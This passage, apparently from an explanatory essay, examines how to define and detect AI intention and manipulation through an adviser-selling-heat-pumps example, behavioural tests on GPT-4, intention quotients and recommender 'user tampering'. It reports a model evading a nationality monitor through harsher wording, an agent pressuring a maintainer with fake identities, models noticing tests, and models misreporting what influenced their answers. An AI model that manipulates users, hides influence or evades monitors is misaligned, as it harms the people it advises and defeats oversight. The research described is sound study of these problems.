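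2. The selling adviser earns 1 point if she turns away from gas. A slanted report will achieve this, but it costs 0.1 because she might complain. A neutral report costs nothing and leaves her view alone.
3. The interested adviser earns 1 point for the accuracy mark and a bonus of 0.3 if she turns away from gas. The full report earns both, and the brief report earns neither.

| Version | Report it chose | Other report | Other report, if her view is certain to change | Does it intend the change? |
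|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Candid | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2. Selling | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 3. Interested | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes, together with the mark |

The candid adviser's brief report is worthless even if the householder is going to change her mind regardless, because it still fails the accuracy check. A guaranteed mark would make it as good as the full report, so the adviser intends accuracy. This calculation doesn't depend on how likely the full report was to change her mind, so the result is the same even if the adviser was certain that it would.

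If the customer's view were guaranteed to change, the selling adviser's payoff from the neutral report would rise from 0 to 1, more than the 0.9 it gets from slanting. It would then choose the neutral report, because she would buy anyway and slanting would risk a complaint.

The interested adviser is a harder case. The brief report would score 1 if the accuracy mark were guaranteed and 0.3 if her change of view were guaranteed. It reaches 1.3 only if both are, so both belong to the minimal set and the adviser intends both. Yet if we removed the bonus, the adviser would still write the full report, which would beat the brief one by 1 to 0. It seems harsh to say that the adviser intended to change her view when the bonus made no difference to what she read.

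One reply is that the formula tests whether the adviser would still act if it already had everything else it wanted, not whether it would act differently without the bonus. Adding a penalty for writing the full report shows this. If the penalty is 0.1, an adviser with a guaranteed accuracy mark would still write the full report to collect the bonus, so her change of view still counts as intended. If the penalty is 0.4, the full report earns 0.9, and the brief one with a guaranteed mark earns 1. With the mark guaranteed, the adviser would write the brief report because the penalty is larger than the 0.3 bonus, so her change of view no longer counts as intended. That seems a fair way to decide whether a bonus is one of someone's reasons.

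The bonus also matters as soon as the options change. Suppose the interested adviser could write a third report, just as accurate as the full one, that wouldn't turn the householder away from gas. It would earn 1, and the adviser would reject it because the full report earns 0.3 more, so the bonus would determine which report she reads. The original verdict therefore reflected a real property of the adviser, though one that couldn't be seen from its first choice.

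### When the adviser could have avoided the effect

If the candid adviser can also choose the third report, that report earns the accuracy mark, doesn't change her view and incurs no extra deduction, so it scores 1, the same as the full report. The adviser has no reason to prefer either and may pick the full one by chance.

On the formula, it still doesn't intend to change her view. Compared with the brief report, the sums are the same as before. Compared with the third report, the two are tied before we guarantee anything, so no effect is needed to explain the choice. (On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, which always uses the best alternative in the reference set, the tie has the odd result that the adviser intends nothing at all, not even accuracy.)

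But someone who judges advisers by their indifference may still find fault. If two reports give the householder the same facts and only one turns her against gas, the difference must come from something like the order of the figures or an alarming tone. The adviser could have removed that influence without giving anything up, and didn't. This is a serious complaint if the full report works by frightening her about carbon monoxide. But if it works by ordering the figures so that they are easier to understand, the third report is worse, because it leaves her confused and therefore still attached to gas. The formula can't distinguish these cases, because the utilities don't include how her view changes.

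The formula has the same limitation when applied to Ward and colleagues' recommender, even if no viewer falls asleep. Half the viewers like comedy and half like drama. The recommender can learn each viewer's taste and show them what they like, or it can show everyone addictive content that they will watch whatever their taste. Both policies get every viewer to watch, and they are equally good by the system's standards. Compared with a policy that ignored people's tastes, both cause the watching intentionally. Only the addictive policy is manipulative, but the formula can't distinguish the two because it leaves out how the recommender gets people to watch.

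### Incentives and arrows

Ward and colleagues connect intention to the *instrumental control incentive*, an earlier idea from Tom Everitt and others. Roughly, a task gives an agent this incentive over a variable if the agent could change its utility by controlling that variable. To check, we start with the best policy, set the variable to the value it would have had if the agent had chosen differently, and leave everything else as it was. There is an incentive if this changes expected utility for every policy tied for best.

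The selling adviser's best policy is to slant the report. If we reset the householder's view to favouring gas, the adviser's score falls from 0.9 to −0.1, so it has an incentive to control her view. The interested adviser also has this incentive, because its score falls from 1.3 to 1. The candid adviser scores 1 either way, so it has no such incentive.

An agent's incentive comes from its task, whereas its intention depends on why it followed its policy. A scrupulous adviser that took over the selling adviser's job would have the incentive to change people's views, but if it wrote neutral reports it wouldn't intend to change them. Even an agent that responds perfectly to its rewards can have the incentive without the intention. The interested adviser that spent 0.4 on its report is an example, since it would still lose the bonus if the householder's view changed back.

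Despite this difference, an incentive over an effect and an intention to cause it both require a path of arrows in the diagram from the decision to the effect and on to utility. If no path leads from the decision to the effect, the agent can't influence it. If no path leads from the effect to utility, guaranteeing the effect can't make an alternative any better, so minimality removes it. The candid adviser's diagram has an arrow from the report to the householder's view but none from her view to utility, so the adviser can't intend to change her view, whatever numbers we choose.

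When there is a path, the diagram alone doesn't determine whether the effect is intended. Ward and colleagues prove that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the effect intended. Other choices may not, as in the example with the 0.4 writing cost.

This makes the criterion useful as an early check, because a developer can draw the arrows long before anyone knows the numbers. Some training methods try to remove the second part of the path. But an arrow is easy to miss. Suppose the company starts asking householders to rate the candid adviser's answers and rewards the adviser for high ratings. If people who have just been won over to heat pumps give higher ratings, a path now runs from the householder's view to the adviser's utility, though nobody decided to reward the adviser for changing minds.

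### Who chooses the variables?

The formula gives exact verdicts, but they depend on which variables someone chose to put in the diagram. This raises the problem of closeness again, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with a version of the trolley problem. Someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley onto a side track that loops back towards five people. A man on the loop will stop the trolley if it hits him. If the diagram has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, and only the hitting stops the trolley, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable stands for both, the person intends his death.

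A seller could use the same trick. He can draw one variable for the customer's belief that the heat pump is cheaper to run and another for whether that belief is false, and give only the first an arrow to the sale. This diagram makes the falsehood a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the single variable is right for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is reasonable, because the diagram is meant to show how the agent sees things, but it doesn't help much with a clever seller, who can easily imagine a true belief that would have closed the sale.

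The arrows between effects matter just as much. In the interested adviser's case, the calculation treated the accuracy mark and the householder's change of view as separate results of the report. Suppose instead that the adviser earns its point when the householder understands the running costs, and that this understanding turns her away from gas. Guaranteeing her understanding then also guarantees her change of view, so the brief report reaches 1.3 after a single guarantee, and the set containing both effects is no longer minimal. The adviser gets the same bonus for the same report, but according to the formula it no longer intends to change her view.

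Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an example with this structure, which Sander Beckers pointed out to them. Studying lowers a student's utility by 1 point, good grades add 10, and the job they lead to adds another 10. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would be too, so the minimal set excludes the job, and under their definition the student apparently doesn't intend to get it. They can fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates what she enjoys about the grades from the grades themselves. But whether she intends to get a job shouldn't depend on whether the model includes that variable. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition that causes the problem, so their definition seems to have it too.

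Guarantees can also describe situations that make little sense. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) asks how much utility the insurance bomber should get in a world where the insurer pays even though nothing exploded. The formula requires this value because it compares bombing the plane with leaving it alone and being paid anyway. Some guarantees are easy to picture for an adviser; a householder might have decided on a heat pump before she asked. It is harder to picture a report that never mentions carbon monoxide making her terrified of it, and to say what the adviser would gain from that.

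### Which alternatives count?

The reference set can change the verdict even when everyone agrees on the diagram. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man can do nothing, save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. Each life is worth 10 points to him, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the effort of any rescue subtracts 1. He saves George because that gives him 9 points, while saving Tom and Jim would give him 8.5.

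If we compare this with doing nothing, he intended to save George, and his shoes are irrelevant. If we add the rescue of Tom and Jim to the reference set, he also intended to keep his shoes clean, because saving two people would have been worth 19 if his shoes had been safe in any case. Most people would want to know about that second intention.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that the reference set include what society regards as the moral choice, along with the default of doing nothing. For an adviser, the obvious candidate for the moral choice is an honest comparison that serves the householder well. A company that compared its slanted report only with silence could say that it intended to give her information. But adding alternatives doesn't always help. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist who chooses a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics over one that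 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values schools and clinics equally, and each programme costs 1 point to run. If the second programme is in the reference set, he would switch to it once the 5 schools were guaranteed, so he apparently doesn't intend to support any clinics. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics.

There may be no neutral way to choose the alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions will depend on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right. In a dispute over an adviser, the company and the householder will want opposite answers, so it would help to fix the alternatives before anyone calculates the result.

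### Agents that don't maximise

All these calculations assume that the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility by its own estimate. Its beliefs can be mistaken, since the diagram represents what the agent believes, but choosing a policy it knows is worse is more of a problem. Suppose the selling adviser knows that a friendly, honest report would also win the householder over, without the risk of a complaint, but slants the figures anyway. The honest report scores 1 and the slanted one 0.9, so if we use the honest report as the alternative, the inequality holds with no outcome guaranteed, and the adviser counts as intending nothing. But the adviser is still manipulating the householder, even if it chose badly, and a salesman who lies out of habit when the truth would have worked is hardly less to blame.

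It is also unclear whether a language model has a utility function. Its training reward and the company's instruction are both candidates, but neither necessarily matches the goal its outputs actually serve. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes a system that uses a causal model in a robustly optimal way, and that it is unclear how far language models do this. They also give a version that depends only on changes in behaviour and needs no utility function.

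Some systems may have no beliefs about effects to put in the diagram. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses programs that learn from reward without building a model of the world. It applies a legal account from Duff, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This account doesn't require planning. A program could be said to want what it is rewarded for, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that have led to the reward. But the paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. Ward and colleagues' formula would be even harder to apply, because it requires the program's own estimate of what would happen if one effect were fixed and everything else could vary.

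Another approach is to apply the definition to the system's designers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) assesses intent "at the design level", so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's design. The alternatives would then be other designs, such as rewarding an adviser for accuracy instead of sales, and the utility would presumably be the developer's. This avoids having to find a utility function inside a language model. But it tests the designers' intent, not the system's, and a finished system can lack the purpose it was designed for or acquire aims that no designer had.

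### One decision or many

Ward and colleagues allow only one decision in each model, though that decision can be a choice of policy for a whole conversation, including what to say if the householder objects. Suppose an adviser begins with a fair comparison and starts pushing for the sale only after she mentions her savings. The model would represent the adviser as having chosen a single conditional plan at the start, even though it may have had no such plan. *Towards Responsible AI* defines intention for agents that face a sequence of decisions, but only where they have perfect information, which an adviser never has about a customer.

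The householder also makes decisions. If she knows that advisers are paid for sales, she will discount what this one tells her, and a shrewd adviser will allow for that. Hammond and colleagues extend the diagrams to several agents who each make several decisions, and include the ways one agent's strategy depends on another's. A definition of intention for such models would have to specify whether guaranteeing her change of view also changes how she weighs the adviser's claims. If she has already decided to buy, she may stop discounting them, and the guarantee would then have altered more than the effect it was supposed to fix.

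Checking every possible set of effects is also slow, since a model with 20 effects has over a million sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding what an agent intends is intractable in general, but they expect that only a few outcomes usually matter to the agent's utility, which would make the problem manageable.

### Adding near-certainty

Neither formula counts the deaths in the insurance bombing as intended, because the bomber would still want his money if the passengers were going to die anyway. To cover such deaths, Ashton adds a clause for oblique intention to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose an agent intends some outcome by its action. It obliquely intends a side effect if either of two probabilities is above a threshold C, which might be 0.95:

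- the probability of the side effect, given the action
- the probability of the side effect, given the action *and* the intended outcome.

The second probability covers the case of a bomber whose bomb will probably not go off. Even if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the probability that the passengers died, given that he gets his payout, is 1.

The clause doesn't mention utility, so a court could apply it without working out everything the agent wanted. It would also apply to the candid adviser. Suppose the adviser's aim is for the householder to understand the running costs, which it thinks is 80% likely. Suppose also that 97% of people who understand the costs turn away from gas, and that nobody who doesn't understand them does. The overall chance that she will turn away is then just under 78%, which is below the threshold, but the chance given that the adviser achieves its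 aim is 97%. Under the clause, the adviser therefore obliquely intends to turn her against gas, even though it wants only to be understood.

The clause also covers trivial effects. Ashton points out that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping, because he can't do both. Similarly, an adviser would obliquely intend the householder to spend ten minutes reading. Nor does the clause require the action to make a difference. If the householder was 99% likely to reject gas before she asked, she is very likely to reject it after reading a fair report, so the adviser would obliquely intend an outcome it did nothing to bring about. The direct definition of Ward and colleagues excludes such cases. A clause for oblique intention could do the same by requiring that some alternative would have made the effect less likely.

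That repair would still cover the candid adviser, because the brief report would have left the householder's view unchanged. Another number in the model could help: how much the adviser would have lost by avoiding the effect. When the only alternative is the brief report, the adviser would lose the whole point for accuracy. When the third report is available, the adviser would lose nothing. If the clause covered only effects that were both nearly certain and avoidable with little loss, the adviser would be excused in the first case and open to question in the second. This resembles Walzer's version of double effect, under which people should reduce the harms they foresee. Someone would still have to judge whether the change of view was a harm, since the easiest way to avoid changing a householder's mind may be to explain the figures badly.

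## How could anyone find out what an AI intended?

The formulas for intention depend on what an adviser expected to gain from each of its options, and nobody can read those numbers off a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of their definition that requires only observing the system's behaviour. An investigator guarantees an outcome whatever the system does, then checks whether the system acts differently. If it does, the outcome was probably part of the reason for its original action.

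### Guaranteeing the outcome

The test works because guaranteeing the outcome leaves the original action as good as it was, so any reason to switch must come from the alternatives becoming better. For example, the selling adviser would switch to a neutral report if the householder were certain to change their view anyway.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their internal definition under two conditions. First, the system must be *robustly optimal*, which means that it chooses the best policy by its own standards after every possible intervention, including ones it has never met. Otherwise, a change of policy might only be a mistake. Second, the system must not keep its original policy when the guarantee makes an alternative equally good. A selling adviser that ran no risk of complaints would have no reason to stop slanting its advice once the sale was certain.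 If it continued, the test would miss its intention.

Real systems meet these conditions only roughly, if at all. The test also covers many things that adapt, including thermostats. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition is broad and say it suits a system better the more the system resembles a rational agent.

They first applied the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was placed directly in front of this agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin could not by itself explain why it went there. Agents trained with the coin in many places did change course when it appeared in front of them, so by the same test they had intended to get it. On an ordinary level, with the coin at the far right,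 both kinds of agent would have run to the right and picked it up.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In one dialogue, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew a tablet unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

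In another dialogue, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana, it simply agreed. When he suggested an apple, it praised the apple and went on hinting. The apple version is a useful control because it shows that naming just any fruit wasn't enough to stop the hints.

They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered him towards "monkey" first and, once he had said that, towards "banana". So the test can detect an intended means as well as an intended end, as it would need to for the selling adviser.

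These dialogues are demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues count any difference in meaning between two replies as a change of course. A language model's replies can also differ by chance or because of small changes in wording. A convincing test would need many runs of each version, with several controls like the apple.

### The translation request

One of their dialogues gave a result that looks wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* give him dangerous knowledge, since it refused when he said he already had that knowledge.

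Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive. In that case it didn't intend to pass on the knowledge, and was like Louis, who ran over a pedestrian without realising that the man was his uncle. Or it may have already understood the instructions, and the extra sentence changed its priority from being helpful to avoiding harm. On this reading, they say, it may have intended to pass on the knowledge.

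Either way, the investigator changed more than the outcome. With a language model, the usual way to guarantee an outcome is to write in the prompt that it has already happened, but the model then treats that sentence as evidence about the person who wrote it. A user who mentions that he knows how to make explosives gives a reader reason to wonder why he wants the translation. Similarly, the ambulance suggests that somebody has taken the man's symptoms seriously. The definition requires the investigator to set a variable, but a sentence from the user mostly lets the model learn the variable's value.

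The problem would be worse for the heating advisers. Suppose an investigator adds "I've already decided on a heat pump" to the householder's question. The selling adviser will stop disparaging gas, but the candid adviser may also stop discussing it, because the householder no longer needs a comparison. In that case, the test can't distinguish the two advisers.

A better experiment would guarantee the adviser the outcome it is suspected of wanting, without telling it anything new about the householder. For example, the company could tell the adviser that this conversation will be recorded as a sale whatever the householder decides. The selling adviser would then lose its reason to slant the figures, while the candid adviser would have no reason to change its advice. The investigator could then restore the normal rules and tell the adviser that nobody will read the report before the householder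 chooses, to find out whether the adviser was using her beliefs to get the sale.

The adviser would have to believe these instructions, but it might suspect a test. Smith and colleagues asked several of Google's models whether the prompts in MASK, a set of honesty tests, looked like prompts from real use. The larger and newer models generally found most of them unconvincing. When asked who had probably written such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. An adviser that behaves well in both versions of an experiment may not intend to slant its reports, or it may have noticed that it was being tested.

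### Working backwards from one episode

Investigators often arrive after the harm has happened, with a record of one episode. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a method for this situation. They model the system's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which is a list of the situations the agent could be in, the actions it could take, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. In each situation, a program calculates three probabilities of reaching the outcome under investigation:

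- P_max, if the agent does everything it can to bring the outcome about
- P_min, if it does everything it can to avoid it
- P_agent, if it behaves as the actual agent does.

The gap between P_max and P_min is the *scope of agency*, and it measures how much difference the agent could make. The *intention quotient* measures where the agent falls within that gap:

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

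A quotient of 1 means the agent did as much as possible to bring about the outcome, and 0 means it did as much as possible to avoid it. The method scores a whole episode by averaging the quotients, with more weight on moments when the agent had more agency.

Here is an invented case with two moments from a conversation about heating. The outcome is that the householder rejects gas.

| Moment | P_min | P_agent | P_max | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
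|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's first answer | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| After she has almost decided | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A plain average of the quotients would be 0.50. The weighted average is about 0.79 because the first answer counts six times as much. In their experiment, Cano Córdoba and colleagues required a quotient of at least 0.75 and an average scope of agency of at least 0.5 before reporting evidence of intention. The adviser meets the quotient threshold, but its average agency is only 0.35, so there would be no verdict yet.

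When a record is inconclusive, the method generates similar episodes in which the agent had more control. The test case was a simulated car that hit a pedestrian at a crossing, on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. Its quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, because even a careful driver might have hit somebody in those conditions. The method then varied the slipperiness, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. With 21 episodes, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope of agency to 0.50, which was enough to find intention.

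The finding was correct, because the researchers had built the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. They also compared this hostile car with a cautious one and a reckless one that ignored the pedestrian. The hostile car scored 0.86 and the cautious one 0.14. The reckless car's score settled at about 0.53, which left no verdict even after 100 episodes. In the original accident, the researchers could not tell the three apart with any confidence.

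Unlike Ward and colleagues' test, the method can't directly separate an intended effect from a side effect, because it measures how effectively an agent brings about an outcome. If accurate figures are the most persuasive thing anyone could show this householder, the candid adviser gets a quotient near 1 for turning her against gas. Generated episodes could help if they included different houses. In a house that suits gas, the candid adviser's figures would favour the boiler and its quotient would fall, while the selling adviser's quotient would stay high.

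They would help less with an adviser that was honestly mistaken. Cano Córdoba's later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, describes a car that misreads 30 as 80 on speed-limit signs. It speeds up in every slow zone and would count as speeding intentionally, although it is trying to obey the limit. The thesis defends this result because other road users face the same danger either way. That may be reasonable when deciding whether to take the car off the road, but it is a poor reason to say the car *meant* to speed. The method doesn't model what the agent believes, so it would also misjudge an adviser with the wrong gas tariff in its files.

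A middling score is also ambiguous. The thesis treats it as a sign of recklessness or negligence, but also says that an agent pursuing several goals may not act optimally for any one of them. The interested adviser, which pursues both accuracy and a bonus, might therefore score much like the driver that ignored pedestrians.

The biggest obstacle is the practical difficulty of modelling a conversation. The model of one short stretch of road had about 120,000 possible situations, and the physics of cars is well understood. Nobody has a comparable model of how householders respond to every sentence an adviser might write. For now, the quotient is mainly useful for conversations as a way of thinking about evidence. An investigator should look for moments when the adviser could have made a difference and give little weight to the rest.

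### Reading the reasoning

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers can be the most direct evidence of a plan. In the "monkey" dialogue, Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to show its reasoning, and it wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first. It then did what it had written. A stated plan and matching behaviour together are much better evidence than either alone, although here the researchers had given GPT-4 the goal.

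Smith and colleagues think that when a model available in 2025 clearly states an intention to deceive, investigators can usually take the statement at face value. A reasoning trace that doesn't mention a plan is weaker evidence that there wasn't one, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. They expect the absence of a stated plan to become less informative as models improve, because a model might do more of its planning without writing it down, write in a hidden code, or reason in a form that isn't language.

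There is now some reason to think this concern was justified. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning it is harder to tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. An investigator who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning has therefore learned less than they would have from a more monitorable model, although the drop in monitorability doesn't show that Astra hides its intentions.

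Reasoning traces are also a poor source of training examples for other methods. Suppose a developer labels an AI adviser's conversations as deceptive whenever the reasoning mentions a plan to mislead. Any conversation in which the adviser had such a plan but didn't write it down would then be labelled honest. A detector trained on these labels might learn only to recognise talk about deception, and it would still get excellent results on tests labelled the same way.

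### The missing answer key

Probes don't rely on the model's written reasoning, but Kwon's experiments showed that the information they find may play no part in the answer. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can't trust a probe for deceptive intent without examples in which they already know whether the model had that intent, and that such examples are surprisingly hard to find.

Some apparent deception may be unplanned. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language. This gets past the monitor and influences the decision, but the model may not have planned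 either effect. It may just have picked up a habit of writing more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues lean towards that explanation but say it needs further investigation. This model may be the closest example in the research to the blind adviser.

Other examples may be performances. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied there had been one, but its reply also described the agent's posture and the mask of calm on his face, as a novelist would. The test would mark this as dishonest, but it seems at least as likely that Gemini treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

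A prompt may also change what the model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the first instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself, then Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it called itself Qwen.

Even a false answer that looks strategic may not be an attempt to deceive. A user told a smaller Google model, Gemma, that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help him build a weapon, and asked for one letter only. Gemma gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. Someone trying to fool him would have kept quiet about it, although Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may have intended to deceive him and done it badly.

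Investigators therefore have to establish the intention in some other way before relying on a probe. Smith and colleagues recommend varying what a model believes and watching what it does. This is a behavioural test, so it has the same problem that prompts can change more than investigators intend. A probe could still help, for example by checking whether the sentence about the explosive changed what GPT-4 took the text to be about.

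### Asking the adviser

The householder could ask the adviser what had influenced its advice. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well models answer this kind of question. The researchers gave models short factual questions along with a suggested answer from the user, and asked them to finish by naming any information they had relied on. To check whether the suggestion had mattered, the researchers asked the same question four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in the four runs without it.

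Zhou and colleagues scored eleven leading models by averaging how often each one acknowledged a suggestion that had mattered and how often it left out one that hadn't. The models did badly, scoring between 0.50 and 0.66, when guessing scores 0.50. Nine acknowledged at most 31% of the suggestions that had mattered. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also acknowledged 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

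Training raised the scores of four smaller open models from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90. The researchers took answers that a model had already written, replaced only the closing statement with a correct one, and trained the model on the results. Training a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning didn't have the same benefit. One such model scored 0.74 for what it wrote in its reasoning and 0.50 for what it told the user.

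Some of the improvement is easier to achieve than it looks. When a model gives a wrong answer that the user has just suggested, it is easy to see that the suggestion probably caused it. It is harder to tell when the answer agrees with the suggestion but the model might have given it anyway. In these cases, the three main trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.82, which is well above chance but not good enough to settle a dispute.

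The training also barely improved attribution for notes in the system prompt, where a company usually puts its instructions to a chatbot. The notes were suggested answers rather than orders to sell something, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes a chatbot will reveal its owner's instructions.

Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models can observe their own workings. A model might learn which kinds of questions and suggestions tend to sway it, just as a person might know that he is susceptible to flattery without noticing each time it works on him. For many purposes this wouldn't matter as long as the model's statements were accurate, but it would matter if an investigator used them in unfamiliar situations, where those patterns might not hold.

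An adviser could also report what influenced its answer without revealing what the answer was for. If the householder mentions that she worries about bills and the adviser puts the price of gas first, both the candid and the selling adviser could truthfully say that her remark influenced them, even though the candid one was answering her question and the selling one had found a weakness to exploit. To train an adviser to report this difference, a developer could rerun conversations without the instruction to sell and teach the adviser to say when its wording would have changed. Zhou and colleagues warn that the labels they use to teach disclosure could also teach a model to conceal influence, and this seems just as true of labels about sales.

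### The fake identities

Evidence about means can be clearer when a system acts in the world. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, a person who looks after a program and decides which changes to accept. A fake identity is useful only because of what someone else believes about it, so it is hard to describe the maintainer's beliefs as a by-product of some other task, unlike the householder's turn against gas, which could be a by-product of an accurate comparison. This evidence supports the claim that the agent used influence on a person as a means.

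It doesn't follow that the agent had a lasting tendency to manipulate people, or that it had worked out how this maintainer would react. It could have been imitating something people do online, as Smith and colleagues' doubts about role play suggest. A follow-up test could recreate the situation with the maintainer already willing to do what the agent wanted. If the agent no longer used fake identities, imitation would seem a less likely explanation. If it still used them, it might be following a habit, like the whining dog.

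### Is foresight easier to establish?

Investigators can now test only narrow claims about intention. They can find out whether an adviser's wording changes when the company promises to record a sale regardless, whether the slant disappears when they remove the instruction to sell, and whether the adviser recommends heat pumps to people whose houses suit gas. These are ordinary experiments that need enough runs and sensible controls. None of them can show that an adviser wants sales in general, because that claim also covers situations nobody has tried.

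Foresight, in its weakest sense, is easier to establish than intent. To find out whether an adviser could have predicted the householder's reaction, an investigator can describe her to the same model, ask it to predict her reaction, and compare the prediction with what she actually came to think. But there is no similar fact against which to check a claim about what the adviser intended.

It is harder to show that the adviser predicted her reaction while it was writing to her, and the behavioural test is little help. Suppose its warning about carbon monoxide terrifies her. If the fear was only a side effect, the adviser would write the same report even if her fear were guaranteed in advance, whether it foresaw the fear or never considered it. An adviser that cares whether it frightens people may show that it predicts their reactions, for example by using gentler words for a nervous householder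 than for a heating engineer. One that foresaw the fear and didn't care would show no such sign in its behaviour.

Probes may be more useful for detecting foresight than intention, because it could be enough to find the forecast inside the model. Investigators could train the probe on cases where they had asked the model for predictions. They would still have to check that the probe was detecting a prediction about this householder and not just the topic of carbon monoxide. Until probes can do this reliably, it may be easier to show that an adviser was trying to change someone's mind than to show that it knew about an effect it wasn't trying to cause.

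## Does it count as manipulation if training produced the influence and no one planned it?

The blind adviser uses its stock phrases because they changed the minds of earlier customers. They may well change the householder's mind too, even though an investigator would find no plan behind them.

Ordinary training can produce such an adviser. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries out different outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose the adviser starts out using two descriptions of an old boiler equally often, and receives a reward whenever a customer books a visit. Out of every 100 customers, 5 book after the neutral description and 6 after a slightly frightening one. If each round of training scales each description's frequency in proportion to its booking rate, then after 25 rounds the adviser will use the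 frightening one about 95 times as often as the neutral one, even if nobody knows why it works or that it is frightening.

### Losing a click to gain one later

A system that learns from longer stretches of behaviour can also learn to change a person in ways that raise its score later. Imagine a website that recommends two articles about heating in a row and scores a point for each click. The householder has a 0.4 chance of clicking on a practical guide, but only a 0.2 chance of clicking on an alarming article about boilers, because she isn't worried about hers. Even if she doesn't click, though, the alarming headline makes her anxious, which raises her chance of clicking on a second alarming article to 0.7.

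| First article | Second article | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if the first article couldn't affect her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | Guide | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Guide | Alarming | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Alarming | Guide | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Alarming | Alarming | 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 | 0.4 |

A recommender that maximizes only the next click will show her two guides. One that learns from total clicks will end up showing her two alarming articles, which get 0.2 fewer clicks than the guides while she is calm and 0.3 more once she is anxious. It could learn this without any concept of anxiety, by keeping a running average for each row of the table and choosing the highest.

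Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied this problem in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* and named it *user tampering*. By their definition, a recommender can learn user tampering if it could raise its reward by influencing the user's opinions. It *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. In such a world, described in the last column of the table, two guides would be the best choice, so the recommender that shows two alarming articles is exploiting user tampering.

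Kasirzadeh and Evans also trained a recommender on simulated people. It made 30 recommendations to each person from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 0.1 chance of clicking on the others. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side made partisan users keener on their own side, an effect based loosely on research about social media. The recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which few users clicked on, and in the second half it showed users their own side's articles. It didn't do this to the centrist user, whom it couldn't polarise.

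The researchers had built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows only that a learning system can find such an effect and use it. More surprisingly, the recommender gained little by doing so. A simple system that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whatever had worked best received similar rewards. Yet every time the researchers repeated the training, it produced the polarising strategy.

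### Incentives that a short-sighted system can't see

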